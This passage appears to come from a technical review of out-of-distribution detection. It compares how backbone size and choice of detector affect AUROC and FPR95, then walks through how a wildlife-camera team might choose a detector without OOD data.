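| Qwen3 0.6B | CLINC150 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | CLINC150 | 90.3% | 90.0% |

On ImageNet-200, the gap shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then to 0.5, although the leader changes. On SST, it shrinks from 17.5 points to 0.2. On CLINC150, there was no gap at the start.

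Barkley and colleagues observed that as DINOv3 models grew, the Mahalanobis scores of ID images spread out, while those of OOD images moved outwards even further. In the normal-score model, $s$ increases but $d$ increases more. The larger models' better detection therefore does not come from more compact ID features.

Larger models did not always do better. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly, from 99.7% for the small DINOv3 to 98.3% for the large one. On SST, the much older language model BERT reached 96.5%, more than the largest Qwen3.

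The result also covers only two detectors, neither of which uses class scores. In the ViT family above, the gap between plain and relative Mahalanobis distance shrank from 6.1 points for the small network to 1.6 for the large one, but the gap between MSP and ViM grew from 16 points to almost 20. A compute-heavy feature-based detector is therefore probably unnecessary with a large backbone, though the choice of detector can still matter.

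With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED on the frozen large DINOv3 reached 94.3%, close to the results of Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers. Strong near-OOD detection on this test therefore no longer seems to require fine-tuning, at least with a backbone trained on far more images.

### A worked choice without OOD data

Suppose a team sorts photographs from wildlife cameras into 200 species. It has labelled images of all 200 but no OOD images, and it is considering three backbones:

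| Backbone | First detector to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original ImageNet-1k recipe, fine-tuned | SCALE | Best average rank across 56 ResNet-50 recipes |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K pretraining, fine-tuned | Plain Mahalanobis, original feature length | 35.7% average FPR95 on ImageNet, against 37.6% for relative and 38.7% for unit length |
| DINOv2, frozen, with a new final layer | ViM | 28.9% on ImageNet, against 33.8% for plain and 41.4% for relative Mahalanobis |

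The team should fine-tune the ResNet without label smoothing or MixUp. If it cannot avoid them, GRAM or nearest neighbour is a safer choice than SCALE. The team should fine-tune the ViT with a small learning rate.

It can then take four kinds of measurement:

1. **Accuracy and confidence on held-out images.** A model with much lower accuracy, or whose confidence does not separate its correct predictions from its mistakes, can be dropped. Differences of a point or two in accuracy should not decide anything.
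2. **Geometry of the ID features.** For the ViT and DINOv2, the team can compute local intrinsic dimension times the within-class slope. Both have 768 features, so width does not distort the comparison, and a lower product counts mildly in a model's favour. The ResNet should stay out of this comparison, because the evidence for the product comes only from transformers.
3. **Synthetic images.** Noise and plain grey frames cost nothing to make. If Mahalanobis distance on the ViT accepts them, the team can add the largest logit as a second detector and flag an image when either one fires. Setting each threshold to flag 2.5% of ID images keeps the total at 5% or less.
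4. **Held-out species.** The team can train on 180 species, treat the other 20 as OOD, and repeat this with different groups. For DINOv2 this means refitting only the final layer and the detector. The other two backbones need fine-tuning again each time, since a network that has trained on a species is no longer a fair test of whether it finds that species unfamiliar.

The fourth measurement deserves the most weight because it compares combinations of backbone and detector on the kind of image the cameras produce. It will probably overstate the performance of the ViT and DINOv2, because their pretraining data are likely to include many of the held-out animals.

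Neural-collapse measures could help choose a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used VGG-13 networks to train a predictor that turns these measures into a shortlist of detectors, then applied it to ResNet-18 networks without using any OOD images from them. They scored each shortlist by how far its best member fell short of the best detector available. On their error measure, the shortfall was 1.02 for near-OOD images and 0.39 for far-OOD images, compared with 2.07 and 2.40 for always using CTM.

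This comparison favours the shortlist, which contained about four to six detectors and so had several chances to include a good one. A team without OOD data would not know which of them to use. Using the predictor also requires knowing whether the OOD images will be near, mid or far. Because the predictor has only been tested between convolutional networks, it could at most inform the choice for the ResNet.

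Even then, the team would not know its real FPR95. The held-out species stand in for new animals and the synthetic images for camera faults, but neither represents a tractor, a hiker or a camera that has slipped to face the sky. The backbone that best detects new species may not be the best at detecting these. To measure the real rate, the team would have to label a random sample of what the cameras record, including images the detector accepted. If the detector accepted 30 of the first 100 unfamiliar images in that sample, the true rate is probably between 22% and 40%.
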